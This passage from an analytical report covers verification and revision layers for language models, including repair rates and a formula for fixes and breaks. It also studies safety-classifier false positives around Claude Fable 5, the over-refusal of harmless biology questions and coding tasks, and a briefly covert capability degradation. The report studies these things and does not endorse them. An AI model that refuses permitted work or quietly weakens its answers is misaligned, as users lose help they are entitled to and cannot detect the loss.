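| Support a wrong answer | Sometimes breaks, more often if documents come first | Usually stays wrong |

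Developers can avoid many of the failures in the middle row by letting the model use its own knowledge when the passages don't contain the answer, but some refusals will then become unsupported guesses. That is a reasonable trade for questions about famous people, which the model probably answers well from memory. For questions about a company's internal rules or a recent medical guideline, the model's memory is a poor substitute for the passages, and a refusal may be the right output.

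Another option is to have the model answer before it sees the evidence and then reconsider. Liu and Gao tried this with the analyzer's notes. It was the only way of presenting them that made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by five points in an exploratory test. It did little against false assurances, but it preserves the first answer, which developers need for a before-and-after count.

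## Whether a flagged failure gets repaired

In the medicines example, the revision layer flagged 120 of the 200 wrong answers but repaired only 60. Researchers disagree about how often rewriting a flagged answer corrects it. Studies of self-correction suggest that the new answer is often wrong too, while supporters of outside evidence expect a model given a reliable source to fix most of the errors the source exposes. Both sides have supporting measurements, and the results depend largely on what the model receives along with the flag.

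### How a failure survives a check

A wrong output can survive a revision layer in four ways:

- The check tests the wrong property.
- The check tests the right property but misses the error.
- The check flags the error without supplying the right answer, and the model keeps its own.
- The flag triggers a rewrite that is also wrong.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew and compliance staff. Each summary had to be in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and include certain sections, such as events and pending tasks. Every summary was valid JSON, but each had at least one required section missing or empty. A check for valid JSON would have tested the wrong property and accepted every summary, no matter how often it was run.

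The engineers then went through the required fields. More than half already existed in the log, so ordinary software could copy them, and the engineers left the model only the decisions that needed judgment, such as which section an entry belongs in. The share of summaries that met the requirements rose from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had recorded no system conditions. Once the software stated that there was nothing to report, the share rose to 73% and then to 100%. The engineers used synthetic logs, 15 of them in the later tests, and measured only whether the sections were present and filled in, so a summary that misclassified an event could still pass.

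A check can also test the right property too narrowly. In one experiment in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), a model wrote programs for 15 tasks, and the pipeline ran one test on each program. All 15 passed, so the model received no feedback, but one program failed the full set of tests. Better feedback could not have repaired that program, because the single test had not detected the failure.

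### Changed answers that are still wrong

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measured how often models' changed answers are right. Five models answered mathematics and science questions, then either reviewed their own answers or took part in a five-round debate among three copies of the same model.

When models changed their answers, more than half of the new answers were wrong in all 14 groups of results, each of which covered one model, one test and one method. The share ranged from 53% when Gemini 2.5 Flash debated graduate-level science questions to 94% when Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, debated school mathematics. The models differed much more in how often they changed their answers. In debates on hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed 9.2% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 1.3%, although the two started with similar accuracy.

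A high share of wrong changes doesn't necessarily mean revision did harm. GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 points from debate on competition mathematics even though 84% of its changed answers were wrong. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that majority voting among the model's three copies explains much of this gain. They also argue that adding agents or rounds can't improve accuracy while most changes are wrong, but that doesn't follow, since many of the wrong changes may only replace one wrong answer with another.

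The paper's own scores suggest that models broke many right answers, as some other self-correction studies found. Yet the paper reports that models rarely changed right answers, and that such cases made up less than 2% of all changes. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to the graduate-level science questions, it changed 126 of about 580 answers over three runs, and about 43 of the new answers were right. If nearly all of the 126 original answers had been wrong, accuracy would have risen by about seven points, but it fell by two.

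To produce that fall, GPT-4.1 must have broken about 55 right answers, or more than 40% of the answers it changed. Answers that the scoring software couldn't read may account for some of the loss, but not most of it. Llama 3.2 1B lost 10 points after reviewing its answers to school mathematics problems, which would also require many broken answers. The paper groups broken answers with changes from one wrong answer to another, so it doesn't show how many there were of each.

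This estimate also makes GPT-4.1 look better at repairing errors. If about 55 of the 126 answers it changed were right to begin with, it changed about 71 wrong answers and corrected about 43 of them. That is roughly 60% of the wrong answers it changed, compared with 34% of all the answers it changed. Random guessing among the three remaining options would have corrected about a third of the wrong answers.

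### A verifier that supplies the right value

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that gives the model the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B answered 528 questions about chemical compounds and materials. Without the check, they made no errors in the molecular formulas of the best-known compounds, but 58% of the formulas they gave for the most recently reported compounds were wrong.

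The verifier is a program that picks out claims it can check, such as the formula of ampicillin, and compares them with scientific databases. When a claim disagrees with the database, the program adds the database value to the prompt and has the model answer again. The share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%. Across 444 model-question pairs, 86 formulas went from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong. These figures exclude the answers in which the program could not read a formula, about 22% of the total, partly because of how the models formatted them.

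The models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors that the verifier flagged, depending on the type of claim. The share of errors that the verifier flagged varied much more, from 19% to 94%, and largely determined how much it helped. It flagged 82% of the errors in molecular formulas but only 19% of those in formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), where the error rate fell from 31% to 24%.

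Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model tested separately, got 50% of its formulas wrong. The verifier did not change this rate because it could not read the subscript characters in the model's formulas. Qwen3-235B gave the wrong formation energy 59% of the time, and the verifier caught none of the 57 errors it could have caught.

Another test confirms that detection was the main obstacle. The researchers gave the models the right formation energy with every question and told them to restate it, so the pipeline no longer had to detect errors. Only 1% of answers were then wrong or missing, compared with 33% with the verifier. This is a best case because the values came from the same records that the researchers used for grading. When they used a live search instead, it found a formation energy for only 23 of 101 materials.

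### A formula for the errors that remain

Polat and colleagues derive a formula that separates detection from repair. It uses five rates:

- *w* is the share of answers that are wrong before the layer acts.
- *d* is detection recall.
- *r* is repair success.
- *q* is the false alarm rate.
- *h* is the share of false alarms that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

A wrong answer becomes right only if the layer flags it and the repair works. This happens to a share *dr* of the wrong answers, so *w*(1 − *dr*) of all answers stay wrong. A right answer becomes wrong only if the layer flags it by mistake and the rewrite breaks it. This happens to a share *qh* of the right answers, which adds (1 − *w*)*qh*. Together these give:

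*share wrong after = w(1 − dr) + (1 − w)qh*

The part before the plus sign is the persistent failures, and the part after it is the new ones. In the example with 1,000 outputs, 20% of answers are wrong at first, detection recall is 60%, repair success is 50% and the false alarm rate is 5%. The layer breaks 20 of the 40 right answers it flags, so *h* is 50%. The formula gives:

*0.20 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.50) + 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16*

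This matches the 140 persistent failures and 20 new ones in the before-and-after table.

The fix rate is therefore detection recall times repair success, and the break rate is the false alarm rate times the share of false alarms that do damage. Separating these factors helps developers decide what to improve. Because detection recall and repair success multiply, raising the lower one by a given number of points increases the fix rate more. In the example, repair success was lower, and raising it by 30 points would leave 124 wrong answers, compared with 130 if detection recall rose by the same amount. In the chemistry experiment, detection recall was lower.

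For molecular formulas, the rates Polat and colleagues measured give an expected error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. This calculation leaves out the six correct formulas that became wrong after false alarms. Including them would add about 1.4 points, raising the estimate to about 5.9%, further from the observed rate.

The formula is exact if the layer changes only the answers it flags and every answer is clearly right or wrong before and after. But developers can't use the formula to predict the effect of changing the detector, because repair success and the false alarm rate may change as well.

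### When more flags don't help

Polat and colleagues ran into this problem when they added a second detector to catch more of the wrong formation energies. The detector has the model answer the same question eight times and flags the answer if the eight versions disagree. Where the program could read the values, detection recall rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate stayed about the same or rose. If repair success had stayed at even 80%, the error rate would have fallen to about 8%, leaving aside harm from false alarms.

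The researchers give two reasons why flagging an answer often fails to repair it. The second detector marks an answer as unreliable but doesn't supply a database value to replace it, so the model often produces another wrong number. Only 46% of the flagged answers that the models rewrote ended up right. The detector was also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, it flagged 94% of the formation energies, including 94% of the correct ones. The model's estimates varied from one attempt to the next whether or not its original answer was right. High recall alone therefore doesn't show that a detector works well, since one that flags every answer has a recall of 100%.

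Supplying a value can also do harm if it is the wrong kind. The band gap of a material is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. One of the databases lists calculated band gaps, which are typically one to two electronvolts below measured ones, while the models usually gave measured values. A simple comparison flagged 116 band gaps as errors, but 107 of them were correct measurements. If the verifier had tried to repair these answers, it would have replaced good values with worse ones, and the models would probably have accepted them, since they readily accept supplied values. The researchers avoided this by accepting either kind of value, and then counted no band gaps as errors.

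An outdated reference value caused similar harm in a test on 35 physical constants. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got all of them right at first, so the verifier could only introduce errors. Their scores fell to 97.1% and 94.3%. All the new errors followed false alarms and disappeared when the researchers corrected the reference value and reran the test.

Even an accurate correction may not reach the final answer. Polat and colleagues wrote 52 tasks that depend on a fact the verifier can check, such as calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula. Checking only the facts did not improve the models' accuracy, which was 83% without the verifier and 80% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers audited 205 of the flags and found that 203 had no bearing on the answer. The verifier also didn't check the arithmetic that used those facts.

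The researchers then added a step that calculated the final answer from the checked facts and supplied it when the model's own answer differed. This step fixed 19 answers and broke 5, raising accuracy to 90%. Most of the gain came from Qwen3-235B, which improved from 73% to 100%. The original verifier was accurate about the facts it covered, but it checked the wrong property, much like the JSON check in Microsoft's prototype.

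### How much of the answer the feedback contains

Nilayam and colleagues only asked models to review their answers or showed them conflicting answers from other copies, whereas Polat and colleagues' verifier supplied the correct value. This difference could explain why most changed answers were wrong in the first study, while models repaired most flagged errors in the second.

The studies also differ in their tasks and in what they measure. Copying a formula from a prompt is easier than redoing a mathematical argument, even with good feedback. Nilayam and colleagues' percentages cover all changed answers, including those that were right before, while repair success covers only flagged errors.

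Polat and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by testing the same models with and without the verifier. When the models reviewed their formation energies without a database, they corrected 35 wrong answers but changed 55 correct answers to wrong ones, and the error rate rose from 31% to 38%. With the verifier, they corrected 45 wrong answers and changed 18 correct answers to wrong ones.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, isolate the effect of feedback more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements are consistent, checked each answer against the machine's safety requirements. If the solver rejected an answer, the model had up to five more attempts. The researchers kept the model, the questions and the solver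 the same and varied only the feedback:

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Rejected answers repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 12.1% |
| A message that the answer was rejected | 10.0% |
| The requirements that the answer violated | 59.4% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 97.1% |

A counterexample here is a specific state of the machine that satisfies the requirements but contradicts the model's answer. If the model omits a required alarm, the counterexample can show the alarm switched on, which nearly gives the model the answer. Each type of feedback was used on only about 30 to 35 rejected answers, but the differences are probably too large to be due to chance. The same solver also decided which final answers counted as correct, so the experiment measures repair with a check that, by its own standard, misses no errors.

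The main experiment by Ray and Goyal shows which details matter. Two models planned short sequences of commands for 50 text adventure games, and a program rejected any plan that contained a command the game didn't allow. In one game, a model tried to open a chest that was already open. The models had four attempts at each game, with these results:

| Feedback after a rejected plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved | Llama 3.1 8B solved |
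|---|---|---|
| Basic error message | 28% | 16% |
| The faulty command and its position | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus up to 12 commands the game would accept | 72% | 58% |

Pointing out the faulty command helped little, perhaps because the basic message already gave its position in the plan. Most of the improvement came from the list of valid commands, even though it didn't show which one would win the game. Giving the same information in ordinary sentences worked about as well. Extra attempts did not make up for missing information. On a subset of 15 games, models that saw only the basic message solved no more games with eight attempts than with four.

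Feedback that leaves out the answer can still work if the model can find the answer itself. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, when an equation fails an automatic check, the checker reports the different values of the two sides and leaves the model to redo the step. The paper groups problems by how often each model had solved them in four other attempts without the checker. About 82% of Qwen3-30B's net improvement came from problems it had solved one to three times. It improved less on problems it had never solved, and it had little room to improve on those it had always solved.

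Polat and colleagues draw a similar distinction. If a model sometimes recalls a value correctly, taking several samples may produce it, but no number of samples will produce a formula the model never learned. That formula has to come from outside the model.

Even detailed feedback has limits. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. GPT-4.1 mini explained the models' mistakes, and it could see the right answer and, for some tests, a full solution. The researchers masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback.

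The explanations helped considerably. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But the models generally fell short of the accuracy the researchers estimated they would reach if they used all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options even after being told these were wrong.

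Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten attempts. Depending on the test and the version, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of the errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. The researchers found no clear link between this resistance to feedback and the models' confidence or their familiarity with the subject.

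These results are compatible with the high repair rates in the chemistry experiment, because Jiang and colleagues withheld the final answer. A model that fails to follow an explanation may still copy a value correctly. Whether the feedback supplied the facts therefore explains much of the difference between the studies, but repair also depends on how much work the feedback leaves to the model and whether the model can do it.

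### BiVerify as a test of the explanation

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mathematics problems that gives a model evidence about its errors without supplying the correct answer. How often the model then repairs those errors helps show whether it needs to be given the answer. The system first works backward, testing whether the proposed answer satisfies the conditions in the problem. It then works forward through the solution, looking for the first step that doesn't follow. Both checks can use software to solve equations, count cases and do exact arithmetic, but a model interprets the results and decides whether the answer passes.

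If a check fails, the system may revise the solution or the check itself. Any change to the solution cancels earlier approvals, so the new version must pass both checks to be accepted. The system runs at most four checks per problem, and if no version has passed both by then, it can return the latest one.

Seven model configurations each answered 170 competition problems, for a total of 1,190 answers. At first, 543 were right and 647 were wrong. BiVerify fixed 261 of the wrong answers (40.3%) and broke 22 of the right ones (4.1%), raising average accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. At these pooled rates, it would improve a generator whose initial accuracy is below about 91%. The most accurate configuration started at 88.8% and stayed there.

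Computed evidence about an answer can therefore lead to many corrections, even when no answer is supplied. Access to software doesn't explain this result by itself, since a rival system, ProgCo-Py, also used Python tools but fixed only 12.2% of the wrong answers and made 4.2% of the right ones wrong.

How the system used its tools seems to have mattered more:

| System | Wrong answers fixed (of 647) | Right answers broken (of 543) |
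|---|---|---|
| ProgCo-Py | 79 | 23 |
| BiVerify, backward check only | 119 | 15 |
| BiVerify, forward check only | 210 | 22 |
| BiVerify, both checks | 261 | 22 |

The forward check led to far more corrected answers than the backward check. It can identify the first faulty step, which may help the model more than a report that its answer violates a condition. But the two checks may also detect different numbers of errors, so these counts can't establish whether the forward check led to better repairs or only caught more errors.

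BiVerify is an imperfect test of the explanation, because its software can solve equations and may sometimes calculate the answer itself. The benefit also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 Mini improved from 22.9% to 70.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved only from 36.5% to 41.2%. Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own work without tools, raised average accuracy across the seven configurations to 52.2%, slightly above ProgCo-Py's 50.3%.

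BiVerify corrected 288 of the wrong answers at some point, but 27 of those were wrong again by the end. A system that keeps revising its answers can therefore undo its own repairs.

Zou and colleagues report how many answers BiVerify fixed but not how many wrong answers it flagged, so the share of flagged errors it repaired is unknown. That share would be 40% if BiVerify flagged all 647 wrong answers, and about 67% if it flagged only 60% of them. Fixing the remaining 386 errors would require better repair in the first case, and both better repair and better detection in the second.

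## When a false alarm counts as a new failure

A user and the company that runs a filter can agree that the filter blocked a harmless medical question and still disagree about whether the block is a new failure. The user lost an answer that the model would have given, but the company may have accepted such blocks in order to stop dangerous requests.

### Moving a threshold or improving the classifier

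Many filters rely on a classifier, a model trained to sort requests or answers into categories. The classifier scores each one, and the filter blocks those that score above a threshold the operator chooses. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells such filters, argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that any attempt to lower the blind-spot rate makes the system less useful, for instance by raising the false alarm rate.

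That is true of moving the threshold on a given classifier, but not of replacing the classifier with a better one. Suppose a classifier gives harmless requests an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average score of 3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Retraining then raises the average for harmful requests to 4. The error rates would be:

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
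|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Original | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Original | 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Retrained | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Lowering the original classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Retraining makes the classifier better at distinguishing the two, so it can miss few harmful requests and still block few harmless ones.

Engineers plot a classifier's possible thresholds as points on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A better classifier has a curve closer to the corner where both error rates are zero. Loukides, who writes about technology for the publisher O'Reilly, points out that no real classifier reaches that corner, but argues that developers should get as close as they can.

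### Why most flags can be false

If harmful requests are rare, most flags will be false even when the classifier is good. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. The retrained classifier in the example flags about 98 of them, along with about 23,000 harmless requests, so only 0.4% of its flags are correct. In general:

*share of flags that are correct = wd / (wd + (1 − w)q)*

*w* is the share of requests that are harmful, and *d* and *q* are again detection recall and the false alarm rate. For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,000.

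A filter can be worth using even if a large share of its flags are false. In this example, the operator blocks about 235 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, which may be worthwhile if the harm is serious enough. That ratio can be much higher with a stricter threshold. Lowering the original classifier's threshold from 2 to 1 stops about 14 more harmful requests but blocks about 136,000 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. An operator could defend that if answering the harmful requests might help someone build a biological weapon, but not if the answers are in any textbook.

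False alarms mostly affect users, while the safeguard mainly benefits the people whom misuse would have harmed. Users and operators may therefore prefer different thresholds even if they agree on all the numbers.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced this choice when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to vetted partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic added classifiers to the public version for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading language models, and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model.

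In the chat apps, most flagged requests were passed to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Developers' own software received a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic prioritized the classifiers' coverage and robustness over their precision to launch sooner.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of requests, so it is not a false alarm rate. The average also combines users with very different rates. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biology student would have encountered the filters far more often than an accountant.

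Users soon reported blocks on harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused a switch to the weaker model the day after launch, though the same question later got a normal answer. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said Fable 5 rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code set off the filter.

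The added layer probably caused nearly all of these failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 reports that Fable 5 refused only about 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in a test run without the production filters.

An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The filters blocked 43 (36%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same setup, so neither the questions nor the testing software can explain the blocks.

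| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one on natural selection in giraffes. The test shows that the filters blocked ordinary coursework in biology, chemistry and medicine, but the 36% depends on the mix of subjects and isn't an estimate of how often typical users were blocked. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high school biology and virology could be due to chance. The test also covers the filters at a single, undated moment, and Anthropic can change them without changing the model.

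In Claude Code, each of these blocks appeared as an error. In the chat apps, the same flag would have produced an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker model that probably does well on high school biology. If its answer is just as good, the system still meets a requirement for a correct answer, although the user didn't get the model they chose.

Whether a fallback is a regression also depends on what it is compared with. A user who gets a worse answer from Opus 4.8 has lost something compared with an unfiltered Fable 5, but not compared with the day before launch, when Opus 4.8 was the best Claude model available to the public. Comparing Fable 5 with and without filters measures what the filters do, because the model stays the same. Comparing with the day before launch helps in judging whether Anthropic should have released Fable 5 with such broad filters or waited.

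### Answers that became worse without notice

Anthropic at first handled requests about building leading language models differently. Fable 5 still answered them, but Anthropic used safeguards to make its help less effective and didn't tell the user. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the original system card, which listed methods such as modifying the prompt and estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

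*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling." According to Understanding AI, critics also worried that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities properly.

Anthropic apologized and reversed the policy the day after launch. It said that these requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those flagged by the cybersecurity and biology filters. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. The company said hidden safeguards could target requests more narrowly, with "very few false positives." Anthropic also warned Goldman that users might see more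 false positives as it refined the classifiers.

The hidden safeguard may have caused fewer false alarms, but each one could do more harm. Users who see a fallback can rephrase the request, try another model or complain, but users who unknowingly receive a weakened answer may rely on it, much as they might trust wrong counts that an automatic repair step had marked as verified. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the operator loses one way of finding them.

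### Changes to the filters from July to September

On June 12, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning of a reported gap in its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

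According to Anthropic, the gap had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. If so, the new classifier's direct benefit was small compared with the trouble it caused programmers, though it may also have made other attacks harder.

Anthropic then published a list of what the cybersecurity filters were meant to block. "Dual use" describes work that can help both attackers and defenders.

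| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, security training | Allow |

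A company might hire a tester to break into its own network. If Fable 5 refuses to help, the tester has lost a legitimate use of the model, but the filter has worked as Anthropic intended. Anthropic also uses "false positive" inconsistently. In this post, the term includes harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose as a precaution, while the Fable 5.1 system card defines it as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. A count based on the second definition could fall simply because Anthropic decided to block more uses.

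In August, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the rules for which content to allow, asked experts for comments, and created new training data from the revised rules. In the company's tests, fallbacks on biology requests dropped by about 85%. Dual-use requests still fell back to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

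Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that distinguishes harmless from dangerous requests more accurately. The 85% figure alone can't confirm this, because a higher threshold could produce a similar reduction. In the earlier example, raising the original classifier's threshold from 1 to 2 reduces blocks on harmless requests by 86%, but the filter then misses about seven times as many harmful ones. Replacing the original classifier at threshold 1 with the retrained one gives the same reduction without missing more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no miss rate.

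Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, and about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity filters in an average Claude Code session. Part of the reduction came from a new policy that lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. The filters used to block these requests on purpose, so allowing them reduces blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

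Some evidence suggests that the cybersecurity classifier also improved. According to Anthropic, it blocked significantly fewer purely defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's had, although more than Opus 5's. It also got the maximum score on the company's set of harmful examples and resisted an automated attacker about as well as its predecessor. These results make it less likely that the company reduced false alarms simply by letting more harmful requests through. But Anthropic chose the harmful examples itself, and a test on which a classifier gets the maximum score can't reveal small differences between versions.

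### False alarms that stop a whole session

A single false alarm can affect much more than one answer. Loukides had set up a routine in which Claude read about a dozen technology news sites each day and summarized the main articles. After a couple of months, Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards flagged the routine. When Loukides asked why, Claude pointed to the phrase "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in a description of one of the sites, which Claude itself had written.

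Loukides changed the wording, but the original session repeated the error whatever he asked, even when he only wanted to save the corrected file to his code repository. The routine worked in a new session. According to Claude, the safeguards assess the entire conversation, so the flagged phrase still counted against every later request. A model's account of its own safeguards is weak evidence, but this one fits what happened.

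Loukides acknowledges that assessing a whole conversation serves a purpose, because someone can divide a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. But after one mistaken flag, all later requests can fail and the user can lose the context built up in the session.

Automated work is especially vulnerable to false alarms because they accumulate over the steps of a task, just as they do over layers. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 steps has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that when one agent delegates work to others, a single blocked request can halt the session that coordinates them all.

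A fallback model can limit the damage. In Anthropic's published tests of Fable 5.1, a fallback model usually completed the tasks where the filters intervened. But on one computer-use test, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every such task. Developers who count only flagged requests would miss this difference, so they also need to count the tasks that fail after a flag.

### The safety margin and its critics

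Anthropic blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifier is less likely to miss a harmful one near the boundary. The margin also gives some protection against people who try to evade the filters, because a small classifier error will usually let through only a request that was probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

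Anthropic gives two further reasons for using broad filters in biology. The first is that harmful and beneficial work can look alike. To develop captopril, a blood pressure drug, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a malicious user could present dangerous work as research of this kind. The second is that the possible harm is catastrophic. Anthropic says the alternative to broad filters was to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months, including for people whose work has nothing to do with biology.

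Loukides thinks the safeguards on the latest models put too much weight on risk and too little on usefulness. He also objects that users don't know where the limits are and that the limits can change overnight, as they did for his news routine. Such changes would be a problem even if false alarms were rare, because people can't plan work around a tool that may stop without warning. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

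Other critics reject the purpose of some restrictions. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI argued that Anthropic increased the imbalance of power by using its best model for its own research while hindering others. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, said that concentrating such abilities slows scientific progress and is bad for humanity overall. A more accurate classifier would not resolve these objections, since it would only enforce the same restrictions more precisely.

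In some cases, a better classifier can't help because an authorized tester and a criminal may send the same request. The operator then needs to know more about who is asking. Anthropic has set up programs that give verified security and life science professionals looser filters. These programs could reduce false alarms without raising the threshold for everyone else, although Anthropic warns that some permitted security work may still be blocked for approved users.

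### The missing figures

Anthropic has published the percentage by which some blocks fell, but not the share of harmless requests its filters block. A 60% reduction could be from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. Anthropic also hasn't published the share of harmful biology requests that the classifier missed before and after the August retraining, or how often the weaker model's answers were worse. Without an estimate of how many requests are harmful, outsiders can't calculate how many harmless requests the filters block for each harmful one they stop.

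The company could settle part of the dispute by running the old and new classifiers on the same requests and publishing the rates of false alarms and misses for each field. The requests would need to include harmful examples difficult enough that neither classifier catches them all. If false alarms fell and misses stayed the same, the classifier improved, but if misses rose as false alarms fell, the company at least partly exchanged one error for the other. The company would need to count separately any requests whose status changed because of a new policy and any failures later in a session.

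A detailed list of missed requests could help attackers, but an overall miss rate for each field would reveal much less. Cunningham and colleagues have published refusal rates and attack results for Constitutional Classifiers++, so some disclosure of this kind is possible. With both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, critics could tell whether Anthropic could have blocked fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. They might still disagree with the company about how many students or programmers it is acceptable to block to stop one dangerous request.

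## How new failures are detected

A product's average accuracy can rise while some of its answers get worse. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system that repairs reported software bugs, before and after a change of model. With the new model, the system fixed 63.4% of 500 bugs, up from 56.4%. But when the researchers sorted the bugs into 52 groups of similar cases, the system did worse than before on 13 of the groups.

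Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many answers change. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) tested changes to the software that runs a model for many users at once. One change stored the model's intermediate results at lower precision to save time and memory. With this change, 63 of 3,380 test questions went from wrong to right and 61 went from right to wrong. Accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the 61 new errors.

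### Comparing the same inputs

To find regressions, developers need a paired comparison, in which they run the same inputs with and without the layer and compare the results item by item. These results fill in the before-and-after table. Only fixes (wrong answers that become right) and breaks (right answers that become wrong) bear on whether the layer helped.

Even a layer with no real net effect will usually produce slightly more of one than the other. In 1947 the statistician McNemar published a test for this situation, which Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted to language models. If a layer makes no net difference, each changed answer is as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's statistic measures how far the counts are from an even split:

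*statistic = (fixes − breaks)² / (fixes + breaks)*

The revision layer in the medicines example fixed 60 answers and broke 20, so the statistic is (60 − 20)²/80, or 20. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 20 less than once in 100,000 trials. This is strong evidence that the layer reduces errors overall.

The test measures net change, so its result doesn't make the 20 breaks acceptable. A layer with 100 fixes and 45 breaks would score slightly higher, at 20.9, despite causing more than twice as many new failures. A layer with 60 fixes and 60 breaks would score zero. Developers have to check separately how many breaks there were and what broke.

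Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. With pairing, the rise from 80% to 84% is about 4.5 times the typical chance difference, compared with about 2.3 times if developers treat the two accuracy figures as coming from different sets of questions. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for models compressed to run faster, ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty 2.2-fold, so real declines look like chance. When a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.79 points of accuracy, the paired test still gave very strong evidence of a real decline.

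### The noise floor

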